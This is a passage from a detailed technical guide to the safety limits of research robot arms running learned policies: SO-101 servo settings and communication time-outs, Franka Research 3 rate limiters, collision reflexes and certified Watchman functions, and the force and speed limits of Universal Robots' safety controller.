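- **A wrong reading.** Suppose a joint is at 0° and the policy requests 2°, but a communication fault makes the program read 60°. With m = 10 the program sends 50°, and the joint swings 50 degrees. Without the clip it would have moved 2.
- **A stuck sensor.** If the sensor itself sticks at 60°, the servo also receives a target of 50° but never detects any movement towards it. It keeps turning until something blocks it.
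- **Slow drift.** A target that creeps by 1 degree per cycle never triggers a 10-degree clip, yet at 30 Hz it moves the joint 90 degrees in three seconds.
- **A crashed process.** The clip is part of the policy's program, so it stops when the program does.

The clip also doesn't use a model of the arm or its surroundings, as an optimization-based safety filter can, so it treats a 5-degree movement into a table the same as one through empty air.

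### Settings inside the servo

The Feetech servo stores its own limits in numbered memory cells called registers, and its firmware applies them even if the Python program has crashed. The code on Traces shows which of them LeRobot writes for the SO-101:

| Setting | Five arm joints | Gripper |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum torque | Not written | 50% |
| Protection current | Not written | 50% of maximum |
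| Overload torque | Not written | 25% |
| Position limits | Written at calibration | Written at calibration |
| Acceleration | 254, to speed up movement | 254, to speed up movement |
| Position gain (stiffness) | 16, half the default | 16, half the default |

The developers say they limit the gripper's torque and current to prevent burnout. A gripper stalls every time it closes on a solid object, so its motor is the most likely to overheat in normal use. The other five servos keep the torque, current and overload values already set by the factory or an earlier program. LeRobot therefore sets no torque limit on the shoulder, which has to lift the rest of the arm.

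The developers describe the overload setting as "25% torque when overloaded", which suggests that an overloaded gripper keeps gripping with a quarter of its torque. But the register's name could instead refer to the load at which protection begins. A builder who relies on this function should stall a gripper and measure its force.

The Korean company ROBOTIS makes the Dynamixel servos in many research arms. According to its *xc430 w150* manual, that servo switches its torque off completely when overloaded and keeps it off until a reboot, which leaves the joint limp. ROBOTIS also cautions that the servo infers its load from its own output, without a torque sensor, so the reading may be inaccurate. This kind of overload protection can save a motor from a long stall, but it is a poor way to limit the force on a person's hand.

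LeRobot sets the position limits during calibration. The user moves each joint through its range by hand, and the program writes the lowest and highest angles into the servo. The wrist roll is an exception and gets a full turn. These limits still apply if the policy crashes, but each covers only one joint. The shoulder, elbow and wrist together determine whether the hand hits the table, so single-joint limits cannot keep it off the table without also ruling out many useful positions.

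The program that runs the policy can rewrite all these settings. The servo has a register called Lock, which LeRobot sets to 1 when it turns the torque on and to 0 when it turns the torque off to change a setting. Dynamixel servos similarly lock their permanent memory while torque is on, and a program can unlock it by turning the torque off. These locks prevent accidental changes during movement, but the program that operates them can still change the limits, even though the servo enforces those limits independently.

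An interrupted calibration can also remove a joint's position limits. LeRobot resets every joint's limits to a full turn, prompts the user to move the joints, and then writes the new limits. If the program crashes before that last step, the servos keep the full range. LeRobot detects the mismatch with its saved calibration file the next time it connects, but a different program might use the arm without checking.

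### Communication time-outs

None of these settings stops a movement when commands stop arriving. LeRobot turns off the torque when the program disconnects normally, and retries up to five times if the command fails. A process that freezes or is killed by the operating system doesn't send that command. LeRobot's setup code doesn't configure a communication time-out in the Feetech servos either, so they keep working towards their last targets.

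Dynamixel X-series servos have a feature for this fault called the Bus Watchdog. The program switches it on by writing a number from 1 to 127, which sets the time-out in units of 20 milliseconds, from 20 milliseconds to 2.54 seconds. If the torque is on and no message arrives within that time, the servo stops and rejects new targets. ROBOTIS does not list loss of torque among the effects, so the servo should hold its position. Writing 0 clears the error but also switches the watchdog off, so a program that recovers from a time-out has to switch it on again.

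I2RT ships its six-joint YAM research arm with a 400-millisecond time-out. If a motor receives no command for that long, it enters an error state, disables itself and goes into damping mode, in which it resists movement but does not hold a position. The Franka Research 3 tolerates only about 20 milliseconds of missing packets. Users can remove the YAM time-out by running a script, `set_timeout.py`, and restore it by running the script with the `--timeout` option. Bulk customers can ask for arms with the time-out already disabled.

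The time-out matters on the YAM because the arm starts in a zero-gravity mode, in which the computer keeps calculating the torque needed to support the arm's weight. If the calculation stops and there is no time-out, the motors keep applying the last torque. Suppose a link needs 10 Nm to hold it horizontal and about 7.1 Nm to hold it 45 degrees above horizontal. If the program freezes at 45 degrees and someone nudges the link up to 60 degrees, gravity exerts only 5 Nm, and the extra 2.1 Nm from the motor pushes the link further up. Once the link passes vertical, gravity pulls in the same direction as the motor, and at 45 degrees beyond vertical their combined torque is 14.1 Nm.

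I2RT warns that this kind of feedback could injure someone, and advises users to give the motors a position target instead of starting in zero-gravity mode. Each motor then pulls towards a fixed angle, which prevents the runaway. But if a table stops the arm from reaching that position, the arm will press on the table.

A third design cuts power to the motor when messages stop. MAB Robotics' motor drives for research robots shut down their output stage after 250 milliseconds without a message, leaving the joint limp.

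| Product | Interval | State after time-out | How to disable it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SO-101 with LeRobot | None configured | Keeps its last target | Not applicable |
| ROBOTIS Dynamixel | 20 ms to 2.54 s | Stops and rejects new targets | Write 0 to the watchdog |
| I2RT YAM | 400 ms | Motor disabled, joint damped | Run a script, or order in bulk without it |
| MAB Robotics drive | 250 ms by default, up to 2 s | Output stage off, joint limp | Set to 0, against the maker's advice |

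All of these time-outs detect a lack of messages on the cable, so they can miss a frozen policy. A Dynamixel servo counts any instruction as communication, including a request for its angle, so its watchdog never acts if one part of a program hangs while another keeps reading the joints. The same could happen with the YAM arms of Xiao and colleagues, whose joint controllers send commands at 100 Hz. The motors would time out after 40 missed commands if the controllers stopped, but not if only the policy froze and the controllers kept repeating its last target. To catch this, the controller itself needs to check how old the target is.

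A time-out can also trigger when the program is working but too slow. In its troubleshooting advice, I2RT attributes time-out errors to a control loop that takes longer than 400 milliseconds. It lists speeding up the loop as the first remedy and disabling the time-out for testing as the second. A user who forgets to turn the time-out back on has no protection against a frozen program. It is safer to run a small separate process that sends commands on schedule and stops the arm if the policy's targets become too old.

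Software can also switch off the servos after a fault. Beam Bots, a robot programming framework, requires the component that manages the servo cable to register a routine that turns off every servo on that cable. The routine can work after another part of the program fails, but not if the computer crashes or the cable comes loose, so those faults require a timer in the servo.

### A policy that freezes above a table

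Suppose an arm is reaching down for an object. The hand is 20 mm above the table, 300 mm out from the shoulder joint, and descending at 0.15 m/s. Because of a depth error, the policy's last target is 30 mm below the table top. The policy process then freezes, and the servos receive no more messages.

To reach the target, the shoulder must turn 9.5 degrees, which moves the hand about 50 mm. A 10-degree clip therefore leaves the target unchanged. The servo's position limits also allow it, because the shoulder often needs to reach the same angle when the elbow is bent.

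**With no time-out**, the hand reaches the table after about 0.13 seconds and keeps pushing steadily, because the servo is still almost 6 degrees from its target. A servo rated at 30 kg·cm (2.9 Nm) can press with at most about 10 newtons at the hand's distance from the joint, in addition to the arm's weight. This is unlikely to harm the table, but the stalled motor turns its electrical power into heat. The push continues until someone cuts the power, the firmware's overload protection acts, or a part fails.

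**With a holding time-out**, the result depends on the interval. If the builder has set a Dynamixel watchdog to 100 milliseconds, the hand travels 15 mm and should stop just above the table. With the 2-second interval in ROBOTIS's example, the hand would press on the table for almost 1.9 seconds before the time-out. After that, most of the push disappears if the servo holds its measured angle, but continues if it holds the last target. A builder can check which happens by unplugging the data cable while the hand presses on a kitchen scale.

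Time-outs that release the arm work well for this fault. With a limp time-out of 250 milliseconds, the hand presses for about 0.12 seconds and then rests on the table under the arm's own weight. With the YAM's damped time-out, the hand presses for about 0.27 seconds, and the result is similar.

Cutting torque when the program freezes works badly if the arm is holding a 1 kg bottle 300 mm above the table. Without friction, the bottle would hit the table at 2.4 m/s after a quarter of a second. Gear friction slows the fall, and the SO-101's 345:1 gears may support the empty arm without power, but a load can overcome that friction. Arms with low gear ratios have less friction and fall faster. VideoSDK holds the arm in position by default when commands are lost, because a loaded arm drops when its torque is cut.

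Damping falls between the two. If the bottle is half a metre from the joint, it exerts a torque of about 4.9 Nm. With damping of 10 Nm per rad/s, the joint would sink at about 0.5 rad/s and the bottle at about 0.25 m/s, which gives a person time to move away.

| Response to lost commands | Target below the table top | Raised load |
|---|---|---|
| No time-out | Presses until something else intervenes | Stays up while the motor can hold it |
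| Hold | Stops, but may keep pressing if already in contact | Stays up |
| Damp | Stops pressing and settles on the table | Sinks slowly |
| Go limp | Stops pressing and rests on the table | Falls |

The gripper needs a separate decision. It can drop its load if it goes limp, even if the arm stays up, but it can trap a finger if it holds. For a small table-top arm, it is usually better to have every joint hold its position after a short time-out, with a torque cap on each, because this keeps the load up and limits how hard the arm can push. LeRobot's default setup for the SO-101 caps torque only on the gripper.

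Restarting the program can also drop the load. When LeRobot connects, it turns off the torque on all six servos while it writes their settings, on the assumption that the arm is in a rest position. If the arm has been holding a bottle in the air since the crash, the user needs to support the arm before restarting.

### Burnt servos and stripped gears

Long stalls damage real arms. Pratkanis (2026), in *Feetech STS3215 Gears Stripped*, reported burning out three servos on an SO-101. The gears stripped when a servo stalled at more than 15% of its maximum torque, or about 4.5 kg·cm. When Pratkanis set the torque limit to that value, the arm could not move. That torque supports only 150 grams at a distance of 300 mm, which is less than the arm has to lift.

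The gears were the weak part in this case. Pratkanis opened a burnt-out servo, found metal gears and guessed that they were too small. If the 15% figure holds for other servos, no fixed torque cap can both protect the gears and let the arm work. Overload protection that allows high torque briefly before reducing it might prevent overheating, but it would act too late if the gears strip as soon as the joint stalls. But the figure comes from one owner's arm, and wear or a bad batch could have lowered it.

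In a reply to Pratkanis, the hobbyist Chris Albertson described burning up several servos of an unnamed model. Their metal gears survived, but the transistors on their circuit boards failed. Albertson put safety checks into a single driver and made all other code use it, which protects against mistakes in that code. Fuses on the power lines work even if the driver fails, though a blown fuse leaves the joint limp.

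Albertson also lowers the supply voltage while developing new software, so that a bug that drives a joint into its end stop does no damage. The lower voltage reduces the motor's torque whatever the program commands, and no program can raise the voltage. This makes the arm slower and weaker, so Albertson restores the full voltage once the software works.

A supply's voltage can also be too high. The user in the Traces session had connected a 12-volt adapter to a 7.4-volt servo, and the servo's firmware returned an input voltage error during setup. But LeRobot's search for connected motors only logs such an error and continues. The user recognized the cause and reported no damage.

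## Franka Research 3: reflexes, rate limits and certified safety functions

Unlike the SO-101, the Franka Research 3 has its own control computer and safety functions that meet an industrial standard. The arm has a torque sensor in each of its seven joints, can carry 3 kg and reaches 855 mm, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Franka Research 3* (2025). Researchers connect their own computer to the arm's control unit through the Franka Control Interface (FCI), which accepts a command every millisecond. Franka Robotics' *Operating Manual Franka Research 3* (2026) lists five kinds of command: joint torques, joint positions, joint speeds, hand poses and hand speeds. With torque commands, the user's program is the controller, and the arm only adds the torque that cancels gravity and friction. With the other four, a controller inside Franka's control unit can calculate the torques.

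The user's computer needs a real-time Linux kernel, a version of the operating system's core that runs urgent tasks on schedule. That kernel does not support NVIDIA's own drivers, so laboratories have good reason to run the policy on a second computer with a graphics card and send the policy's targets to the first.

Three sets of limits apply to the arm:

| | libfranka's filter and rate limiter | Command checks and reflexes | Watchman safety functions |
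|---|---|---|---|
| Where they run | User's computer | Franka's control unit | The robot's safety system |
| Who can change them | Anyone who edits the program | Franka fixes the command limits; the user's program sets the reflex thresholds | A user with the Safety Operator role |
| At the limit | They alter the command and the arm keeps moving | The arm stops with an error that the program can clear | Usually a category 1 or 2 stop |
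| If the user's program crashes | They stop working | They keep working | They keep working |
| Safety rating | None | None | Mostly PL d, Category 3 |

### The filter and rate limiter on the user's computer

Programs use the FCI through libfranka, an open-source C++ library that can alter each command before sending it. Franka Robotics' guide to the library, *libfranka*, describes a low-pass filter, which smooths sudden changes, and a rate limiter. The limiter caps acceleration and jerk in motion commands and how fast torque can change in torque commands.

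Suppose a controller has a stiffness of 600 Nm per radian and the policy's target jumps by 0.01 rad, or about half a degree. The controller's torque then jumps by 6 Nm in one millisecond. That is a rate of 6,000 Nm/s, six times what the arm accepts. In the first cycle, a simple low-pass filter with cutoff frequency f passes this share of the jump:

share = Δt / (Δt + 1/(2πf))

With Δt = 1 ms and libfranka's default cutoff of 100 Hz, the share is 39%. The torque therefore rises by 2.3 Nm in the first millisecond, more than twice the permitted rate, so the filter alone does not keep a command within the limits. The rate limiter enforces them by spreading the 6 Nm over six milliseconds.

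Franka Robotics says both functions make control more robust to lost network packets, but strongly recommends switching them off for the first tests of a new controller. Limiting a jumpy signal can make the arm unstable, because the limited torque lags behind the torque the controller calculated. If a joint is oscillating, a damping torque that arrives late can push in the direction of motion and make the oscillation larger. With both functions off, a jump in the command stops the arm with an error, and the programmer can find the cause.

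According to Franka Robotics' *CHANGELOG*, the company turned the rate limiter on by default in version 0.4.0, in June 2018, and off again in version 0.10.0, in September 2022. The guide still describes it as on by default since version 0.4.0. The programming reference, *Class Robot*, lists it as off by default, with a warning that it "could distort your motion!" The low-pass filter has been on by default since version 0.5.0.

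Franka Robotics' *FR3 Compatibility Matrix* lists only libfranka 0.10.0 and later for the Franka Research 3, so the rate limiter is off by default in every version meant for this arm. The older default, which left the limiter on, applied to its predecessor, the Franka Emika Robot. A program written for the older arm can therefore lose its rate limiter when it is moved to the new one, even if its code stays the same. Programmers can avoid this by setting the option explicitly.

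Since libfranka 0.11.0, the rate limiter has used speed limits that depend on the joint's position. The 2026 operating manual still gives an installation command for libfranka 0.10.0, which predates this change. The manual is written for system image 5.10 (the version of the robot's own software), and Franka Robotics' *Robot System Version Compatibility* pairs images from 5.9.0 onwards with libfranka 0.18.0 or later.

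A small rounding error can also stop the arm. In version 0.18.0, Franka Robotics began storing the robot's reported state in less precise numbers. It reversed the change in version 0.20.0 because the arm was reporting torque jumps that had not happened. Near 87 Nm, the less precise format can be off by about 0.000004 Nm. Over one millisecond, that amounts to 0.004 Nm/s, enough to push a command calculated at exactly 1,000 Nm/s over the limit. Bronars and colleagues capped their torque rate at 990 Nm/s, which leaves more than enough margin for such an error.

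### Command checks on the control unit

The control unit checks each command it receives, whether or not libfranka has altered it. For joint positions, it works out speed, acceleration and jerk from successive commands:

speed = (q_now − q_previous) / 0.001 s

It calculates acceleration from successive speeds in the same way, and jerk from successive accelerations. If a program passes the 0.01 rad jump straight to a resting joint 1 as a position command, the results are far outside the limits:

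| Quantity | Result of the jump | Limit for joint 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 10 rad/s | 2.62 rad/s |
| Acceleration | 10,000 rad/s² | 10 rad/s² |
| Jerk | 10,000,000 rad/s³ | 5,000 rad/s³ |

The control unit aborts the motion if a command exceeds the jerk limit. From rest, that limit allows a first step of only 0.000005 rad, so the user's program has to spread each of the policy's targets over many cycles.

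The speed limit also falls as a joint approaches the end of its range. For joint 1 moving towards its upper limit, Franka Robotics gives the constants for this formula:

v_max = √(2 × 6.0 × (2.9007 − q)) − 0.6599

The speed limit is the braking bound √(2ad) minus a fixed margin, kept between zero and 2.62 rad/s, where a is the deceleration and d is the distance left to the end of the joint's range. At 2.70 rad the joint has 0.2007 rad left, so √(2ad) is 1.55 rad/s and the limit is about 0.89 rad/s. Braking from that speed at 6 rad/s² takes 0.066 rad, a third of the distance left. The limit starts to fall at about 2.00 rad and reaches zero at 2.86 rad, about two degrees before the end of the range. A joint moving away from the end can still move at full speed.

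For users who prefer fixed limits, the company suggests keeping joint 1 within ±2.3476 rad and below 2 rad/s. But the formula's limit at 2.3476 rad is only 1.92 rad/s, so a program that uses the suggested values could exceed it near the edge of that range. The other six joints have the same small mismatch.

Torque commands are subject to fewer checks. The only violation that always aborts one is changing the torque faster than 1,000 Nm/s. At that limit, torque can rise by 1 Nm in each 1 ms cycle, so a command can go from 0 to the 87 Nm maximum of the four large joints in 87 ms, and to the 12 Nm maximum of the wrist joints in 12 ms. For commands that set the hand's motion, Franka Robotics lists maximum joint torque only as a recommended condition, which the arm meets by adjusting the motion.

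The torque-rate limit protects the gears from shocks but does little to protect a person within reach. If a faulty controller raises the torque on joint 1 at the full permitted rate, and the arm's inertia about that joint is 2 kg m², the joint turns only 3 degrees in the first 87 ms. By then it is moving at 1.9 rad/s, and with the arm fully extended, the hand is moving at 1.6 m/s. At about 104 ms the joint passes 2.62 rad/s and the speed check stops it. By that point the hand has travelled 80 mm and is moving at 2.2 m/s.

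The control unit also monitors the range of the torque sensors, the arm's power and the distance between parts of the arm. In the libfranka guide, Franka Robotics warns that an arm under torque control can still hit itself if a program drives its parts together at full speed. According to the company's *Franka Research 3 Latest Releases*, system image 5.8 fixed self-collision detection so that it works under torque control. Even when detection works, the arm needs room to brake.

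### Missing packets

The user's program has less than about 0.3 ms per cycle for its own calculations. If a command arrives late or not at all, the control unit assumes constant acceleration for motion commands or constant torque for torque commands. After 20 missing packets in a row, or 20 ms, it stops the control loop with an error.

The arm doesn't move far in that time. If joint 1 is turning at 1 rad/s and accelerating at 10 rad/s² when packets stop arriving, it turns another 0.022 rad and reaches 1.2 rad/s before the stop begins. With the arm fully extended, the hand moves 19 mm.

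Occasional packet losses cause a different problem. When the next packet arrives, the control unit compares it with the value it had assumed. A difference of just 0.00002 rad changes the calculated acceleration by 20 rad/s², twice the limit. A poor network connection can therefore abort a smooth movement, and Franka Robotics added the rate limiter mainly to deal with this.

A connection that repeatedly loses up to 19 packets in a row never triggers the 20-packet stop, even though the arm spends most of its time following commands the robot has assumed in place of the lost ones. The robot reports its command success rate, so a program can monitor the rate and stop the arm when it drops.

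Like the servo time-outs on low-cost arms, the packet rule also misses a frozen policy if a separate controller keeps sending commands.

### Collision reflexes

The control unit uses the torque sensors and a model of the arm to estimate the external force on the hand and the external torque on each joint. The user's program sets two thresholds for each estimate. The robot reports a contact when an estimate exceeds the lower threshold, and registers a collision and stops when it exceeds the upper one. This stop is called a reflex. The program can set different thresholds for when the arm is accelerating and when it is moving at constant speed.

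An example program in the 2026 operating manual sets the force thresholds for contact and collision to the same value, 20 N. Its torque thresholds range from 20 Nm at the base to 12 Nm at the last joint. The thresholds for joints 5 and 6 are 16 and 14 Nm, but the motors in those joints can apply only 12 Nm, so a slow push by the wrist will normally reach the force threshold first.

Twenty newtons is about the weight of a 2 kg object. If the gripper picks up a 3 kg object and the program does not enter its weight, the force estimate changes by 29 newtons and triggers a reflex. A lighter object can be more dangerous because it does not trigger one. Suppose the gripper holds a 1.5 kg object, again without its weight entered, and the arm presses it down on someone's hand. The object's weight pulls the gripper down with 15 newtons while the hand pushes up, so the estimate is 15 newtons too low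 and the reflex acts at 35 newtons instead of 20.

Fast movements can trigger false reflexes, because the force estimates are less accurate when the arm accelerates hard. For tasks that involve contact, Franka Robotics tells users to raise the thresholds, because otherwise the arm stops whenever it grasps an object or pushes on a surface. The control unit cannot distinguish contact with a part from contact with a person, so if a laboratory raises the threshold to 60 newtons for an assembly task, the arm can also press on a person with 60 newtons before it reacts. The reflex also starts only after the force passes the threshold, so it is better suited to a slow squeeze than to a fast impact.

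Franka Robotics warns that these monitors, including the reflexes, do not meet any safety standard and "do not guarantee any safety to the user". The company intends them to help researchers develop and test controllers.

The user's program can also clear a reflex after a collision with a single command, `automaticErrorRecovery`, without anyone approaching the robot or pressing a button. The company advises programmers to check the error message first, in case the fault is critical. A program that skips this check and resumes the same movement could repeatedly press on a trapped hand, up to the threshold each time. Unattended training needs some automatic recovery because a learning policy often bumps into things, but it is safer to limit the number of resets and wait for a person if a second reflex occurs in the same place.

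### Certified functions in Watchman

Watchman is the part of Franka's browser interface where users set up the safety-rated functions. Its main functions are:

| Function | What the robot monitors | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Safely limited Cartesian position | Whether the flange, elbow, wrist and tool stay inside or outside a chosen box | PL d, Category 3 |
| Safely limited Cartesian speed | Speed of the same points | PL d, Category 3 |
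| Safely monitored standstill | Whether those points stay still | PL d, Category 3 |
| Safe end effector power off | Switches off the 48-volt supply to the gripper | PL b, Category B |

The emergency-stop input, the enabling buttons, two further safety inputs and all three stop categories also have the PL d, Category 3 rating. Some internal functions that monitor joint positions and speeds, for instance while the brakes open, have the same rating. Franka Robotics' *Product Manual Franka Research 3* (2024) states that functions outside its table of safety functions are not safety-rated and that users may not rely on them.

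A Watchman rule combines a condition, an area, a function and a reaction. For example, a rule could take effect when someone crosses a light curtain wired to a safety input, limit the robot's hand to 0.25 m/s everywhere, and trigger a category 2 stop if it goes faster. Users can create up to 16 rules for "Work", the scenario for autonomous movement, and another 16 for "Assist", in which a person guides the arm by hand.

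The robot cannot sense a tool's shape, so the user describes it with up to five spheres. The robot monitors the surface of each sphere for position limits, but only the centre for speed limits. If a tool extends 0.3 m beyond the last centre and the wrist turns at 2.5 rad/s, the tip can move 0.75 m/s faster than the monitored point. The company advises placing a sphere's centre at the end of any long object.

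Users also have to allow for the stopping distance. Franka Robotics' *Hardware Manual Franka Research 3* (2026) lists a maximum stopping angle of 0.803 rad and a maximum stopping time of 0.735 seconds for a category 1 stop of joint 1. With the arm fully extended, the hand would travel almost 0.7 m during that stop. An area limit therefore needs either a wide margin around people or a speed limit that shortens the stop.

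Only a user with the Safety Operator role can edit the rules. After a change, that person must test and confirm the affected functions, print and sign a report, and then activate the new configuration. Testing a position limit includes moving the arm in and out of the chosen area to see whether Watchman reports a violation. The system creates a checksum for each configuration, so a laboratory can later tell whether it has changed. Watchman also rejects an imported settings file if someone has tampered with it.

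This makes the configuration of the limits much more independent than that of a reflex threshold, but the protection depends on who holds the passwords. An administrator cannot edit safety rules but can create a Safety Operator account. Anyone who plugs a computer into the arm's base can start a rescue system without a password, and that system offers a factory reset. If one researcher holds every account, the independence of the rules depends on that researcher's habits.

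### What system image 5.10 changed

Before system image 5.10, a laboratory could not use Watchman's Cartesian position or speed limits while its own program controlled the arm through the Franka Control Interface (FCI). Franka Robotics warned in its 2024 product manual that the FCI could not control the robot while either function was active. In the June 2026 operating manual, this warning applies only to images before 5.10.

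Laboratories that ran learned policies through the FCI therefore had no certified way to limit the hand's speed or keep it out of an area. They could clip the policy's actions, add a safety filter and lower the reflex thresholds, but none of these has a safety rating. A certified speed limit was available when the arm ran Franka's own apps, which are more predictable than a learned policy.

The emergency stop and the safety inputs did not have this restriction. A laboratory could put the arm behind a fence, connect the gate switch to a safety input and have a standstill rule stop the arm when someone opened the gate. This worked if people stayed out while the arm moved, but it did not help a researcher who had to stand at the same table, correct the policy by hand or replace objects between attempts. That person depended on unrated limits and on someone pressing the emergency stop in time.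 If a colleague takes half a second to react, a robot hand moving at 1 m/s travels 500 mm before it begins to stop.

With image 5.10, a laboratory can set a certified limit of, say, 0.25 m/s and still send its own commands every millisecond. The limit still applies if the policy makes a mistake, someone removes the clipping code or the user's computer crashes.

According to Franka Robotics, the control unit tries to avoid violating the rules during a movement. If the arm exceeds a speed limit, the robot first slows it down under monitoring, and stops it only if it does not slow as expected. A laboratory should test this with its own controller, especially under torque control, where the user's program determines the motion. A controller that responds to the slowdown by increasing its torque would work against the limit and could cause frequent stops. As with a safety filter above a simple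 monitor, it makes sense to set the policy's own speed limit slightly below the certified one.

The documents leave some doubt about older software. The June 2026 hardware manual for the first version of the arm covers images 5.4.0 to 5.8, and its change log records the removal of warnings about the Cartesian position function. The operating manual still applies the restriction to every image before 5.10, so users of older images should not assume it has been lifted. The company's compatibility matrix lists images only up to 5.9.2, so a laboratory that needs a certified combination of arm and software should ask the company about 5.10.

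The 2024 manual also printed the FCI warning above the internal joint position monitoring function, which users cannot switch on or off. This may be a misprint, or the function may have been inactive under the FCI. The 2026 warning covers only Cartesian limits. A laboratory with older software should ask whether the certified joint limits are active during FCI control before relying on them.

Research use does not remove the duty to assess risks. According to the 2024 manual, the EU's Machinery Directive requires a CE declaration for a robot that becomes permanent laboratory equipment but not for a temporary setup for a single experiment, though both need protective measures. Franka Robotics' *FR3 certification remarks* caution that FCI and research use can deviate from the product manual.

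### The default "Work" scenario

The 2026 operating manual contradicts itself about the rules that come with the arm. In one passage, Franka Robotics says that the "Work" scenario has no rules by default and that it has not validated the scenario in advance. In another, it says the scenario comes with rules that stop the arm when either of the two extra safety inputs opens. The 2024 manual also describes these standstill rules.

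When a laboratory connects a light curtain or a gate switch, opening the input stops the arm if the rules are present, but can leave its movement unaffected if they are missing. The laboratory can check the scenario in Watchman for the rules, then open each input while the arm moves slowly with nobody in reach.

On either reading, "Work" has no default limit on the hand's speed or position. Image 5.10 allows such limits to be combined with the FCI, but a Safety Operator still has to create them, so the update alone adds no protection against a policy that moves the arm fast.

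### Recovery after a certified stop

After the arm violates a Watchman rule, it does not move again until someone completes a recovery. For a speed violation, a user only has to confirm a message. For a position violation, a user has to release the brakes and guide the arm out of the forbidden area by hand. A user with the basic Operator role can do both. Only a Safety Operator can recover a joint whose position the control system has lost, for example after a power failure with the brakes open.

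During recovery, the robot switches to a fixed recovery scenario, and the rules of the original scenario are inactive. Suppose one of those rules keeps the arm out of the area around a chair, and the arm stops just inside that area. The rule won't apply while someone guides the arm out, so anyone sitting in the chair should move first. Franka Robotics requires whoever installs the robot to include these recovery scenarios in the risk assessment.

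Image 5.8 added the Desk API, a web interface that lets a program open the brakes, activate the FCI and clear safety violations. Clearing a violation does not change the rule, so the next violation will stop the arm again. But if a script clears every violation automatically, nobody has to look at what went wrong before the policy resumes.

A certified stop can also make the gripper drop its load. When the arm loses power, it sinks a few centimetres before bolts lock all seven joints and hold it up. But by default, an emergency stop or any other category 1 stop also switches off the gripper's power. A Safety Operator can change this setting, but a gripper that stays powered could trap a finger. For heavy or fragile objects, a gripper that keeps its hold without power and can be opened by hand is better.

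## Universal Robots arms: a separate safety controller

Universal Robots makes six-joint arms for factories. Researchers also run learned policies on them. SHaRe-RL, for example, did so on a UR3e with a software force limit. Each arm has two controllers. The standard controller runs programs, plans movements and accepts commands from outside computers. The safety controller monitors the arm and removes drive power if the arm passes a limit. The safety limits stay active while a policy sends commands to the standard controller. Franka's certified limits on the hand have worked the same way since system image 5.10.

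### Two branches that can each cut the power

Universal Robots' *Safety system for industrial robot*, a patent first filed in 2014, describes a design in which no single hardware or software failure can make the arm dangerous. Current products may differ in detail. The safety system has two branches, either of which can cut the power. Separate teams write the software for the two branches, which is compiled with different compilers and runs on different microprocessors, so a single bug is less likely to disable both. Sha's objection to building several versions of a complex program applies less here, because writing a fixed set of checks twice is a much smaller job than writing a motion planner twice.

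Each joint also has two position sensors, one on the motor side of the gears and one on the arm side. One branch reads the joint's angle directly, and the other calculates it from the motor's rotations. With 100:1 gears, for example, 25 turns of the motor should move the joint by 90 degrees. If the two angles disagree, the robot stops, so a stuck sensor cannot leave a joint turning, as it can on an SO-101.

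The two branches cannot protect against a wrong value that both use. They rely on a model of the arm and its payload, the load it carries. According to the error list in Universal Robots' *C283 Safety system*, script commands can set the payload's mass and centre of gravity, as well as the direction of gravity. The safety system rejects values outside the allowed range, but a value inside the range can still be wrong. A user's program can therefore affect a certified function without changing any of its limits.

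### Limits and tolerances

The manual's table of safety functions is simplified. Universal Robots' *e-Series and UR-Series Safety Functions* links to a fuller document, dated November 2025 and still available from the company in April 2026. Universal Robots lists a tolerance for most limits but does not say whether the true limit may be above or below the setting. A cautious integrator (whoever builds the arm into a working setup) should assume that it can exceed the setting by the full tolerance.

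| Limit | Tolerance | Example setting | Value to plan for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint speed | 1.15°/s | 60°/s | 61.15°/s |
| Tool and elbow speed | 50 mm/s | 250 mm/s | 300 mm/s |
| Force at the tool and elbow | 25 N | 120 N | 145 N |
| Momentum | 3 kg m/s | 10 kg m/s | 13 kg m/s |
| Power | 10 W | 80 W | 90 W |
| Stopping time | 50 ms | 300 ms | 350 ms |
| Stopping distance | 40 mm | 200 mm | 240 mm |

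If a risk assessment allows 140 newtons of force, the integrator should set the limit no higher than 115 to allow for the 25-newton tolerance. Tolerances matter most at low settings. An extra 50 mm/s raises a hand's kinetic energy by 44% at 250 mm/s, but by only about 10% at 1,000 mm/s.

The arm slows down to stay within its joint position and speed limits, and stops if slowing is not enough. Universal Robots says integrators don't need to add a stopping distance to a joint position limit, because the arm brakes before reaching it. However, the company's error list includes an error for joints that have passed a position limit. For this error, Universal Robots suggests checking whether the payload setting is wrong or someone moved the arm too fast in Freedrive, the mode for guiding it by hand.

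Users can define safety planes, flat boundaries that the tool or elbow may not cross. These planes have a tolerance of 40 mm, so a plane 500 mm from a chair guarantees only 460 mm of clearance. The speed function monitors the tool and the elbow, because no point between them can move faster than both.

The **momentum** limit is meant for brief impacts. If the moving part of the arm behaves like a 10 kg mass, a limit of 10 kg m/s permits speeds up to 1 m/s. Adding a 5 kg object lowers the maximum to 0.67 m/s.

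**Power.** The robot limits the sum of each joint's torque times its speed. It does this by reducing torque while maintaining speed. If only one joint is moving, an 80 W limit permits 80 Nm at 1 rad/s but only 40 Nm at 2 rad/s.

**Stopping time and distance.** The robot continuously checks whether it could still stop within the set time and distance limits, and slows down if it could not. If the hand can brake at 5 m/s², a 300-millisecond limit permits 1.5 m/s, while a 200 mm limit permits 1.41 m/s, so the distance limit is stricter. If a heavy load cuts the braking to 3 m/s², the time limit becomes stricter and permits only 0.9 m/s. According to Universal Robots, integrators who use these functions do not need to re-measure the arm's stopping performance periodically.

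Integrators can also enter a second, lower set of limits that a safety input activates, for example when a scanner detects someone approaching. The lower limits take full effect within 500 milliseconds. A hand moving at 1 m/s can travel half a metre in that time, so the scanner has to detect people early.

### How the force limit works

The safety system continuously calculates how much torque each joint may apply without exceeding the force limit at the tool or elbow. For one joint pushing at right angles to its lever arm, a simplified version of the calculation is

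allowed torque = expected torque ± F_max × r

where F_max is the force limit and r is the distance from the joint to the tool. In the patent, the safety system calculates the expected torque from the joints' positions and speeds and the distribution of mass in the arm. It also estimates the actual torque from the motor current.

Suppose the force limit is 120 newtons, the tool is 0.8 m from the joint, and the joint needs 30 Nm to hold the arm up. The permitted torque range is 30 ± 96 Nm, or −66 to 126 Nm. If the arm folds until the tool is 0.4 m away and the torque needed to hold it up falls to 15 Nm, the range narrows to −33 to 63 Nm. A fixed torque limit of 126 Nm would allow the folded arm to push with almost 280 newtons.

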